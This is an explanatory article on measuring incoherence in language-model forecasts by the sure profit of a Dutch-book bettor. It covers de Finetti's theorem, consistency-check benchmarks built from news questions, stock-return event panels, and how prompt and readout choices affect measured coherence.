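# Measuring logical incoherence in language-model forecasts by the sure profit a bettor could make

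## Why inconsistent probabilities can be exploited by a bettor

Language models can answer questions about the future with a probability, such as a 35% chance that a party will win the next election. Two such answers can contradict each other, as when a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of not happening. Anyone can see the error before the outcome is known, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

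Researchers now measure the size of contradictions in a language model's probabilities by treating them as prices at which the model must trade, and computing how much money an opponent could make for certain. The idea predates language models by most of a century.

### Probabilities as ticket prices

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone sure of the event would pay up to 1 for the ticket, and someone who thinks a coin is fair would value a ticket on heads at 0.50. In general, a person's probability *p* for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. For example, if she believes the probability is 30% and buys at 0.30, she expects to gain 0.70 three times in ten and lose 0.30 seven times in ten, for an average gain of zero. Selling at 0.30 also has an expected gain of zero, so she has no reason to refuse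 either trade.

The bettor (also called an arbitrageur or trader in papers) is an imagined opponent who may buy or sell any quantity of tickets at the model's prices. The bettor uses only the logical relations between the events and needs no opinion about the future.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on each candidate for 0.60, where each ticket pays 1 if that candidate wins. The bettor collects 1.20 and pays out at most 1, because at most one of the two can win. The profit is 0.20 if either wins and 1.20 if a third candidate does. Each ticket is fairly priced according to the model's probabilities, but buying both guarantees the model a loss. A set of bets that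 profits the bettor whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

If the model gives each party a 40% chance, the bettor buys both tickets for 0.80 and receives 1 if either party wins. This is a Dutch book only if one of the two parties must win. If a third candidate has any chance, the bettor could lose the 0.80, and forecasts of 40% for each party and 20% for everyone else are coherent. A researcher who wrongly assumes that one of the two must win will therefore find a contradiction that does not exist.

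Nobody bets against the model, which is awkward for philosophers who use Dutch books to argue that people *ought* to have consistent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the "sure loss" is a loss only if someone places and settles the bets. A person with inconsistent beliefs can decline to gamble, and an opponent who took the wrong side of every bet would give her a sure gain. The argument also assumes that anyone who accepts two bets separately must accept both together at the sum of their prices, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, but a person who saw the second bet coming might well turn it down.

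The bettor's best guaranteed profit can measure inconsistency even if no money changes hands, because it is zero when the probabilities are consistent and positive when they are not. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) studies predictions that nobody can trade on, and it interprets the "profits" as degrees of inconsistency rather than financial returns.

### De Finetti's theorem

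Anyone can spot the 60/60 slip by eye. It is much harder with fourteen events built from four ranges of a stock's next-day return, some of them unions of others, which is the basic set in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments. It would be good to know whether a search for Dutch books catches every possible contradiction in such a set or only the crude ones. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, supplied the answer, which is that it catches all of them. (A different result of his, about exchangeable sequences of observations, usually goes by the name "de Finetti's theorem" in textbooks.)

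Take finitely many events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model states for $E_i$. The events divide the possible futures into atoms $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$, the finest mutually exclusive outcomes that these events can tell apart. The election has three: the Democrat wins, the Republican wins, somebody else wins. Write $M_{ij} = 1$ if event $E_i$ happens in atom $\omega_j$, and $M_{ij} = 0$ if it does not. A bettor who buys $b_i$ tickets on $E_i$ (a negative number means selling) pays $b_i p_i$ and receives $b_i M_{ij}$, so the bettor's total profit in atom $\omega_j$ is

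$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

A Dutch book is a choice of $b_1, \dots, b_n$ that makes this sum positive for every $j$. The probabilities are coherent if some single probability distribution could have produced them, that is, if there are weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, none negative and together summing to 1, such that

$$p_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} M_{ij}\,\pi_j \quad \text{for every } i.$$

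The probability of each event is the total weight of the atoms in which it happens. The theorem is that no Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

If the weights $\pi_j$ exist, a Dutch book is impossible. A ticket on $E_i$ costs $p_i$ and pays $p_i$ on average over the atoms under those weights, so its average profit is zero. The same is true of any combination of tickets, so the bettor's profit cannot be positive on every atom.

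*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* proves the other half geometrically, crediting the proof to de Finetti. The proof treats a list of *n* probabilities as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each atom is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens in it and a 0 for every event that does not. In the election, the three atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Coherent probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of these points, which here fill the triangle with those corners. The model's answer, (0.6, 0.6), lies outside the triangle, beyond its longest side.

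The nearest point of the triangle is (0.5, 0.5), and the step from the model's answer to that point determines the bets. The step is −0.1 in each coordinate, so the bettor sells a tenth of a ticket on each candidate, collects 0.12 and pays out at most 0.10. The sure profit is 0.02, or 0.20 with full tickets, as before.

The recipe works in any number of dimensions because the set of coherent points is convex. Let *p* be the model's point, *c* the nearest coherent point, and *w* any corner. Since *c* is the nearest point, the whole set lies on or beyond the hyperplane through *c* perpendicular to the line from *p* to *c*. Every corner is therefore at least as far from *p* as *c* is, measured in the direction of *c*. With stakes $c - p$, the bettor's profit in the atom with corner *w* is $(c - p)\cdot(w - p)$, which is therefore at least the squared distance from *p* to *c*. In the election,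 that squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the guaranteed profit just computed.

The theorem is useful for testing models because it is an "if and only if" statement. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a set of answers admits no Dutch book, no further test of those same answers can show that the model's probabilities are irrational. A hand-picked list of checks doesn't guarantee this, because incoherent answers can pass every check on it.

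However, this guarantee covers only the events on the list. Any single probability between 0 and 1 is coherent by itself. Giving each party a 40% chance of winning is also coherent, but if the model is then asked for the chance that neither wins and answers 30%, the total is 110%. Adding questions can expose a contradiction but can never remove one. The theorem also takes every logical relation between the events as given, so it requires the model to be logically omniscient, an idealisation in which a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This requirement is easy to meet for an election but demanding when the logic is hard to work out.

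### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A coherent forecaster can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar describe one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can make a Dutch book against this person, whatever events the questions cover, because a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one outcome is still a probability distribution. A bettor who had looked at how stocks behave could win a fortune, but this would not be a Dutch book, which uses no knowledge of the world.

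Judging forecasts against the world takes outcomes. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events that a forecaster put at 70%, about 70% should have happened. Accuracy is a matter of how close each forecast came, and the usual gauge is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (p_k - o_k)^2,$$

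where $o_k$ is 1 if the *k*-th event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, and Paleka and colleagues use that figure as the mark of random guessing, dropping models that do worse from their comparison.

A forecaster can easily have some of these properties without the others. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is coherent and perfectly calibrated, and has a long-run Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster who looks at the clouds can score much better. A model that gives 90% to one party and 15% to its only rival is incoherent, because the total is 105%. A bettor can make a sure profit of 0.05 by selling the model a ticket on each party that pays 1 if that party wins.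 Yet if the first party wins, the model's forecast is more accurate than a coherent 50% for each, with an average Brier score over the two questions of about 0.016 instead of 0.25.

Incoherence is still linked to accuracy. The corners of the triangle are the possible outcomes, and the Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that comes true, divided by the number of questions. If a set of forecasts is incoherent, the nearest coherent point is closer to every corner, so it always scores better, whatever the outcome. Over the two election questions, 60/60 scores 0.26 if either party wins and 0.36 if neither does, while 50/50 scores 0.25 in all three cases. The gain can be small, like the 0.01 when either party wins, and the coherent replacement doesn't add knowledge that the forecaster lacked.

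### Scoring forecasts that have no answer key

A typical test for a language model compares its answers with a key. A question about 2035 has no key until 2035, and decisions often depend on long-range questions like this. Paleka and colleagues give two reasons to distrust testing the model on past events instead. Outsiders often do not know what text a model was trained on, so they cannot rule out that it has already read the outcome. Some kinds of question, such as pandemic questions before 2020, also have no useful past cases to test on.

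Measuring coherence doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so a researcher can score forecasts on the day the model makes them. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 groups of related questions about events up to 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar scored forecasts of a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead. Questions about the future are also safer for this measure because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, a model that had memorised the outcomes would show no incoherence at all. On old questions, leaked outcomes would therefore inflate measured coherence as well as accuracy.

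In the first work in this line, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked the broader question of how to find mistakes in a system that outperforms every human judge. They tested consistency checks on chess engines, legal predictions and forecasts. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

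Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on four kinds of relation, with a separate formula for each. For an event and its negation, they measured how far the two probabilities were from a total of 1, and for a question in several wordings, the largest gap between the answers. In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, objected that scores in such different units could not be compared or added up. They also thought the formulas misjudged the size of violations. The negation formula gives answers of 50% and 60% the same score as answers of 89% and 1%, although in the second case the 1% implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event and the 89% only about 8 to 1. Their replacement, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, measures every violation by the sure profit of a bettor who trades against a market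 maker with a logarithmic pricing rule, and they applied it to ten kinds of relation. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposed going back to de Finetti's theorem and testing a whole set of answers at once, in a paper that he first wrote in February 2026 and revised that August. The experiments with Sarkar followed in September, with a score equal to the largest sure profit per unit staked, which a linear program (a standard routine for optimising under linear constraints) can compute. The newer method detects any inconsistency in the set, but the researcher must know every logical relation among the events, which is easy to arrange for ranges of a stock return and much harder for questions taken from the news.

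## Building sets of logically related questions

A Dutch book guarantees a profit only if the bettor is right about which outcomes are possible. A consistency check therefore combines a logical relation among questions, such as one being the negation of the other, with the condition this relation puts on their probabilities, in this case that they add up to 1. The condition follows mathematically from the relation, but whether the relation holds depends on how the questions are worded. Most of the work of building a test goes into making sure that it holds.

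### Ten consistency checks

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. In the table, $p(A)$ is the model's probability for event $A$, and $p(B \mid A)$ is its probability for $B$ given that $A$ happens. In the examples, which all concern one traveller's morning, $A$ is rain (60%), $B$ is a late train (50%) and $C$ is a missed connection.

| Check | Condition | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1$ | equality | A dry morning has a 40% chance. |
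| Paraphrase | $p(A) = p(A')$, where $A'$ is $A$ in other words | equality | "Will it rain?" and "Will there be rain?" both get 60%. |
| Consequence | $p(A) \le p(D)$, where $A$ implies $D$ | inequality | Rain at some point this week has at least a 60% chance. |
| AND | $\max(p(A)+p(B)-1,\,0) \le p(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(p(A),\,p(B))$ | inequality | Rain and a late train together: anything from 10% to 50%. |
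| OR | $\max(p(A),\,p(B)) \le p(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\,p(A)+p(B))$ | inequality | At least one of the two: anything from 60% to 100%. |
| AND-OR | $p(A)+p(B) = p(A \text{ or } B) + p(A \text{ and } B)$ | equality | If both together have 42%, at least one has 68%. |
| BUT | $p(A \text{ or } B) = p(A) + p(B \text{ and not } A)$ | equality | 68% is 60% for rain plus 8% for a late train on a dry morning. |
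| Conditional | $p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(A \text{ and } B)$ | equality | If rain makes a late train 70% likely, both together have 42%. |
| Double conditional | $p(A)\,p(B \mid A)\,p(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = p(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C)$ | equality | If she then misses the connection half the time, all three have 21%. |
| Expected evidence | $p(B) = p(B \mid A)\,p(A) + p(B \mid \text{not } A)\,(1-p(A))$ | equality | 70% on wet mornings and 20% on dry ones average to 50%. |

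Seven of the conditions are equalities, which forecasts must match exactly. Consequence, AND and OR are inequalities, which a range of forecasts can satisfy. Two probabilities chosen at random would satisfy the consequence condition half the time and the negation condition almost never, so passing a consequence check is much weaker evidence of coherence than passing a negation check.

Forecasts can also pass separate checks and still contradict each other, because each check allows a range of answers. Suppose a model gives rain and a late train 50% each, both together 40%, and at least one of them 90%. The AND condition allows up to 50% for both, and the OR condition allows 50% or more for at least one, so the model passes both checks. But the AND-OR condition requires those two answers to total 100%, and they total 130%.

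The choice of checks also determines which trivial strategies succeed. A model that answers 50% to every question meets seven of the ten conditions, failing only BUT, conditional and double conditional.

### From headlines to tuples

Paleka and colleagues began with yes-or-no forecasting questions, which they call base questions. Each has a short title, a body that defines what counts as a yes, and a date by which the answer should be known.

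The questions include 242 from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast public events. These came from a pool of over 500 that were due to resolve, and did resolve, between 1 May and 15 August 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o screened the pool for questions with titles that matched their bodies, precise criteria and a connection to real events, which removed more than half.

The researchers derived another 2,621 questions from the news in several steps. GPT-4o picked out 744 articles that reported something definite enough to ask about, from a set of 1,019 published in July and August 2024. Language models drafted 832 questions from these 744 articles, and 221 passed validation. Some articles contradicted each other. For example, one reported that Joe Biden had confirmed his candidacy, and a later one reported that he had withdrawn. The researchers therefore dropped the older of any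 two very similar articles.

Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so questions drawn from articles, like these 221, usually have the answer yes. To correct for this, the researchers had GPT-4o write variations that changed one or two details, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. This brought the total to 4,763 questions. A model from the search company Perplexity then looked up the answers online, and the researchers discarded questions that it could not settle or where its answer conflicted with the article. Of the 2,621 questions that remained, at most 221 came straight from an article, and the rest are variations.

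For the long-range set, GPT-4o generated 1,000 questions that resolve by or in 2028, using topic tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA" and six sample questions as a guide to style. The prompt gave 1 October 2024 as the date of writing to avoid questions about past events. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. The researchers built the released benchmark from 900 verified questions of this kind, with 300 groups of related questions for each of the ten checks.

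A group of related questions is called a tuple. A negation or a paraphrase needs one base question, most of the other checks need two, and the double conditional needs three. Combining base questions at random produces absurd questions, such as Paleka and colleagues' example of SpaceX's valuation in 2030 given a rise in Sri Lankan rice production by 2040. For each check, they had a language model explain why anyone might care about each of 2,000 candidate combinations and score it from 0 to 10, and they kept the top 200. The model's instructions give a Trump victory combined with economic growth the following year as an example worth asking about, and a Trump victory combined with a new deadlift record as one that isn't. Some odd pairs still passed the filter. The published example of an expected-evidence tuple includes questions about whether the space industry's annual revenues will exceed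 $1 trillion given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterm elections, and given that they do not.

GPT-4o then wrote the combined questions. In ordinary English, "Will it rain or will the train be late?" sounds like a request to choose one, so the instructions for OR call for wording such as "Will either of the following occur", followed by a lettered list. They also require the model to include every detail from both question bodies, because a forecaster will see the combined question without the originals.

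The researchers could have avoided this rewriting by printing the two original questions side by side and naming the logical operation. They chose not to, partly because models might behave differently with such an unnatural format. The rewritten questions are more natural, but their logic is less reliable because, as the researchers concede, writing correct criteria for a combined event is difficult and only the newest models can do it.

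Finally, another call to a language model was meant to filter out tuples whose logic was faulty. For consequence, the model is instructed to reject any pair that needs an extra assumption. One example in the instructions is inferring that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents in 2050 from the premise that at least half of the world's population will live there. This inference assumes that the world's population, now 8 billion, will not fall below 6 billion.

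### Panels of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar avoided the problem of wording by choosing events whose relations follow from their definitions. They divided a stock's return on the next trading day by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 trading days, so a result of 1 is a rise of typical size for that stock. They sorted the result into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more.

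Every event that these ranges can express is a set of them. Four ranges have 16 subsets. The empty set can never happen and the full set must happen, which leaves 14 events worth asking about: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. A fixed set of events like this, scored together, is called an event panel. No language model has to verify that "from −1 to 1" is the union of "from −1 to 0" and "from 0 to 1".

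The panels cover up to four days. The two-day panel has 14 events for each day and 24 that link the days, such as a rise on both days, or a return in the lowest range on the first day but not on the second. The three-day and four-day panels add patterns of rises and falls across three or more days. Each longer panel includes every event in the shorter ones.

| Days covered | Atoms | Events in the panel |
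|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 52 |
| 3 | 64 | 122 |
| 4 | 256 | 248 |

The one-day panel contains every question that the four ranges allow, but the longer panels contain only a small fraction. The two-day panel's sixteen atoms can form 65,534 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The panel includes questions about 52 of them, and De Finetti's guarantee covers only those 52.

Andrews and Sarkar ran their experiments on 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date. The returns came from CRSP, a standard academic database of American share prices. The dates run from 15 August to 23 December 2025, after the 5 August release of GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight OpenAI model they tested most heavily. They chose this period so that the model could not have read the outcomes in training. They kept only stocks with 60 trading days of earlier returns, five days of later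 ones and a matching news headline from before the market closed. They drew 50 dates at random from 10,000 such stock-days, then two stocks on each date. Using two stocks per date allowed joint questions, such as whether both will fall sharply, which add 16 events to the 14 for each stock.

This control over the logic makes it possible to vary how tightly the events constrain each other without changing the number of questions. In one experiment, every set has four questions about the ranges for stock A and four joint questions about A and B. In a "linked" set, the joint questions split one of A's ranges according to where B lands, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, each joint question concerns a different range of A, so its probability only has to be no larger than the probability of that range. The linked set has one more equality,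 and the model was more incoherent on it, which fits the earlier point that inequalities are easier to satisfy.

### Natural questions or certain logic

The two designs have nearly opposite strengths. People ask about referendums and product launches, so users could encounter the contradictions that Paleka and colleagues found. Few people will ask a chatbot for the chance that a normalised return falls between −1 and 0, as Andrews and Sarkar do, although they point out that traders on prediction markets bet on ranges of stock returns. They also acknowledge that their results are not direct evidence about other subjects.

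The panels are better at detecting contradictions that spread across many questions. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election, a 0% chance that any two both win, and a 100% chance that at least one of any two wins. Each pair of candidates passes negation, AND, OR and AND-OR, because two exclusive events at 50% each can add up to 100%, but the three together add up to 150%. Paleka and colleagues score each tuple separately, so a test made of pairs would miss this contradiction, while a panel that included all three candidates would detect it.

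To use a panel of news questions, the researcher must decide which combinations of answers are possible, and ten yes-or-no questions have up to 1,024 combinations. If the researcher includes one that cannot happen, the bettor must also profit in that outcome, so the test misses some contradictions. The test will find false contradictions if the researcher leaves out a combination that can happen, such as a third candidate winning an election. False contradictions are worse than missed ones in a study meant to show that models are incoherent, so a researcher in doubt should include the combination.

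A less ambitious compromise is to apply the stock-return design to other numbers people ask about, such as inflation, a party's vote share or next July's highest temperature. These can be divided into ranges just as well.

### How a faulty tuple looks like incoherence

Some of Paleka and colleagues' example questions contain the kind of mistake that can ruin a tuple. In one from Metaculus, the title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the deadline in the body is a year later, 31 December 2030.

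Suppose the language model that writes the negation relies on the title and asks whether SpaceX will fail to land anybody by the end of 2029. A perfectly coherent forecaster then reads the bodies of both questions. She thinks there is a 5% chance of a landing before 2030 and a 10% chance that the first landing happens during 2030. She correctly answers 15% to the original question and 95% to the supposed negation, which add up to 110%.

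The bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on each answer, collects 1.10 and expects to pay out 1. But if the first landing comes during 2030, both tickets pay, and the bettor loses 0.90. By the forecaster's probabilities, the bettor has a 90% chance of gaining 0.10 and a 10% chance of losing 0.90, for an average of zero. The forecaster's prices were therefore fair, and there was no Dutch book.

The test would still record one. Under Paleka and colleagues' formula for negation, her answers get a log-market score of 0.03, three times their threshold for a failed check. A forecaster who reads only the titles would answer 5% and 95% and get a perfect score, so this faulty tuple rewards skimming over careful reading.

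Paraphrases can go wrong in the same way. Another printed question is whether India will report a successful winter crop of wheat and rapeseed. One sentence defines success as yields that match or exceed the five-year average, and a later sentence requires production at least 5% above that average. A rewording that kept only one of these definitions would describe a different event, and a forecaster should give it a different probability. The error carried over to the variation about Pakistan, which has the same two thresholds.

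Combined questions are especially prone to errors when their parts have different deadlines. If one part is due in 2027 and the other in 2030, a careless writer may give both the later deadline. A forecaster may then reasonably think the conjunction more likely than the part due in 2027, which violates the AND condition. Paleka and colleagues' software sets the resolution date of a combined question, for instance to the latest date among its parts, so the question keeps the separate deadlines only if the language model copies them into the text.

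A conditional question may never have an answer. If the morning turns out dry, nobody can say whether the train would have been late in the rain. Paleka and colleagues treat bets as cancelled when the condition isn't met, so the bettor neither gains nor loses. If the test counted those bets as lost, the traveller's 70% for a late train given rain would look much too high, because the ticket would pay only on the 42% of mornings with both rain and a late train.

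The ranges in a stock panel may not cover every outcome. When Andrews and Sarkar ask about a trading day ten years ahead, the company may no longer exist by then, in which case its return falls in none of the four ranges. A forecaster who put the chance of this at 20% would reasonably give the four ranges a total of 80%, and a bettor who considered only those ranges would appear to have a sure profit of 0.20. The prompt therefore tells the model to assume that the stock is still listed and to give no probability to its disappearance.

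The frequency of faulty tuples in the news-based sets is unknown. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate of under 5% for the answers they attached to questions, but they don't report one for the logic of the tuples. GPT-4o wrote and verified the combined questions and was also one of the models tested. If it misses an error when verifying a tuple, it may well miss the same error when forecasting, and would then look more coherent on that tuple than a model that noticed the error.

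Faulty tuples matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the measured incoherence. Even a perfectly coherent model will fail some of them, so its score will never reach zero. A serious error in a tuple can produce a large score, so researchers should start by reading the tuples with the largest violations by hand.

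## Asking the model for its probabilities

Researchers get probabilities from a language model through elicitation, which means choosing a prompt, a session, an answer format and a way of reading a number from the reply. They have to do this because the model produces text and does not keep a list of probabilities to look up. A poor choice can create contradictions that the model would not otherwise show, and some choices hide contradictions that are there.

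Andrews and Sarkar's standard query opens with two fixed sentences telling the model that it is a probabilistic forecaster and should estimate the probability of the requested event from the information supplied. The query then gives the date, the stock's last 60 normalised returns, the four ranges and one event, such as a return below −1 on the next trading day. The model must reply with a single number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. The researchers ask about each event in a new session, changing only the question, so the model cannot see its previous answers.

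They gave GPT-OSS-120B this query and then changed one feature at a time. On their scale, probabilities for an event and its negation that total 101.6% give a sure profit of 0.008 per unit staked, and a total of 116% gives 0.08.

| Change to the standard query | Effect on the sure profit |
|---|---|
| Ask about an event and its complement together | falls |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | rises |
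| Ask about all 14 next-day events together | falls almost to zero |
| Add how often each range occurred in the last 60 days | falls |
| Prescribe a forecasting procedure | rises a lot |
| Name the company | rises somewhat |
| Name the company and add a news headline | rises a lot |
| Average the answers over five passes | falls slightly |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | rises for most notes, by up to about ten times |

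When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a trading day two, five or ten years ahead, one event at a time, the starting mean profit was only 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Rounding to whole percentages can't explain these profits. It would move a coherent forecaster's prices by at most 0.005 each, so a bettor with a total stake of one could gain at most 0.005.

### One event per session, or the whole panel at once

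A model that sees the whole panel can settle on probabilities for the four ranges and get the other ten answers by addition. If the fourteen questions are asked in separate sessions, it has to arrive at the same four numbers each time without seeing its earlier answers. GPT-OSS-120B was much more coherent when it saw the whole panel, and the remaining sure profit was about as large as rounding would produce.

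Pairing an event with its complement helps less, because the query doesn't connect that pair with the other six pairs. The model can make each pair total 100% and still give 15% to a return below −1, 35% to a return from −1 to 0, and 60% to a return below 0, although the first two add up to 50%.

The loosely related pairs did worse than no pairing. In five of these pairs the two events overlapped without one containing the other, and in two they could not both happen. Perhaps a second event with no simple relation to the first distracts the model, like the irrelevant notes, but the experiment doesn't test this.

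The choice between separate sessions and a joint query depends on what the researcher wants to know. People usually ask about one event at a time, and different people ask about related events in different conversations, so separate sessions measure the contradictions that users could meet. Andrews and Sarkar treat separate sessions as the standard for this reason and don't expect ordinary users to request a whole panel. The joint query measures whether the model can keep its answers consistent when it sees all the questions together. A good score on the joint query is not evidence that the model's answers are consistent across separate sessions, as GPT-OSS-120B shows.

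Asking the questions one after another in a single conversation is a poor compromise, because each answer depends on the earlier ones and therefore on the order of the questions. Experimenters can't fully avoid this problem with people, who remember their earlier answers, but they can with a model by asking each question in a new session. In the joint queries, where the model sees all the events together, Andrews and Sarkar listed them in random order.

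### The same role and the same information

The prescribed procedure told the model to count how many past returns fell in each range, use the proportions as starting estimates, and then apply its judgment to the requested event. The proportions from a single count add up, so using them unadjusted would give coherent forecasts. The procedure may not have helped because the model had to recount 60 returns in each session and could make different mistakes each time. The last step also encouraged it to adjust each event's probability separately. The frequency table, which lowered the profit, gave every session the same finished count. This explanation fits both results, though Andrews and Sarkar didn't test it directly.

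A company headline is relevant to the forecast, so adding it to the prompt should change the probabilities. If the news makes a fall more likely, the combined probability of all other outcomes must drop by the same amount. Adding the headline made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, so the model did not adjust its answers consistently across questions.

The irrelevant notes came from the person requesting the forecast. One was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Others mentioned a morning coffee, savings invested in the company, or fear or optimism about the stock. An unrelated number can cause incoherence even if it appears in every session. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 60% and its complement 40%, and the note moves each answer halfway to 70%. The answers become 65% and 55%, which add up to 120%.

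The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and a note saying that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut-feeling note is a less clean test than the battery note because it refers to whichever event the query asks about. The requester therefore seems to believe in a 70% chance of the event in one session and a 70% chance of its complement in the next, so a forecaster who gave that opinion a little weight would be responding to different evidence each time. The optimism note doesn't have this problem, since a forecaster could respond coherently by raising the probability of gains and lowering that of losses.

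The role matters because a model trained on text by many people may answer differently depending on whom the prompt sounds like. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this for a simple case. Half of the training text comes from an author who says that a claim is true, and half from one who says that it is false. A prompt can be in either of two styles, and each author uses his own typical style with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ measures how strongly style reveals the author. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of

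$$\frac{1+\rho}{2} \text{ in the first style and } \frac{1-\rho}{2} \text{ in the second.}$$

With $\rho = 0.4$, the two answers are 70% and 30%. A bettor can sell a ticket on the claim at 0.70 in one style, buy it back at 0.30 in the other, and keep 0.40 whether or not the claim is true.

Style is evidence about the author, so one can object that the model has done nothing irrational. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's choice of wording is not evidence about the claim itself. Measurements should therefore keep one role and one style throughout, because otherwise the score may partly reflect a difference between two characters. Researchers can measure the effect of the role by varying it deliberately and reporting that result separately.

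### One pass, an average, or more reasoning

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. If contradictions came from this randomness, averaging repeated answers would remove many of them. For example, a model might give an event and its negation probabilities of 60% and 50% the first time, then 55% and 35% the second. These pairs total 110% and 90%, but their averages, 57.5% and 42.5%, total 100%.

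On Andrews and Sarkar's score, the sure profit against prices averaged over several passes is at most the average of the sure profits against the separate passes, because a bettor facing the separate passes can choose a different bet for each one. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions. At a temperature of 1, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five passes 95% of the time, so its contradictions were mostly stable and averaging brought only modest gains.

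Temperature is hard to hold fixed across models. The providers Andrews and Sarkar used for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept a temperature setting, so those models ran at whatever temperature the provider had chosen.

The amount of reasoning before the answer may matter more than the number of passes. Andrews cites an experiment by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens complied much better with the standard axioms of rational choice among gambles. That experiment concerned preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts. Researchers should at least record the reasoning setting, because a change in it could look like a difference between models.

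### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated samples

Asking the model to write a number is the simplest readout, but there are others. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one accordingly. If the researcher asks a yes-or-no question and has access to these probabilities, the estimate is

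$$\hat p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})},$$

where the division removes any probability on other tokens. A researcher without that access can ask the same question many times and count. If the model answers "yes" in 12 of 16 sessions, the estimate is 75%.

These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared them mainly on a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family, using factual questions instead of forecasts. For stated confidence, they had the model answer a question and then rate how likely its answer was to be correct. For token-based confidence, they asked the model whether the answer was true or false and read the token probabilities. For sample-based confidence, they collected 16 answers, had a language model group those with the same meaning,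 and calculated each group's share of the answers.

Stated and token-based confidence were almost always close to 100%, whether or not the answers were right. When the model gave several different answers to one question over the 16 attempts, it assigned high confidence to most of them. The total confidence across the different answers differed from 100% by an average of 506 percentage points for stated confidence and 413 for token-based confidence. Sample-based confidence passes this test automatically because sample shares always total 100%.

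A test of entailment gave the opposite ranking. Matta and colleagues compared confidence on two-step questions, such as "Which river runs through the city where Mozart was born?", with confidence on the second step alone, "Which river runs through Salzburg?" The second question supplies the answer to the first step, so confidence on it should be at least as high. The near-certain estimates violated this condition on only 4.9% of questions, compared with 31.0% for sample-based confidence, because a model that is almost 100% sure of everything can hardly be less sure of the easier question.

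Matta and colleagues conclude that saturated estimates hide incoherence that sampling reveals. The evidence for saturation is strong. Sample-based confidence also separated right from wrong answers much better. It was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 56% and 60% for the other two methods and 50% for guessing.

The 31% is harder to interpret, because a coherent model can violate the entailment condition. Suppose a coherent model is 95% sure that Mozart was born in Vienna and certain that the Danube runs through Vienna. Asked which river runs through Mozart's birthplace, it will be at least 95% confident in "the Danube". If it knows little about Salzburg, it may be only 40% confident about which river runs through that city. These beliefs are consistent. The model's confidence is lower on the second question because that question replaces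 its false belief about Mozart's birthplace with the true one, and it knows less about Salzburg's river.

Sampling error adds more violations. A share of 16 answers has a standard error of up to 0.125, so if a model had the same confidence in both questions, chance would often give the wrong one the higher estimate. Matta and colleagues argue that noise isn't the cause, because sensitivity to rewording rose by 16% when they went from 4 samples to 16. But that result is about paraphrases, so it doesn't show how many of the entailment violations are noise.

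### When a sampling frequency is a belief

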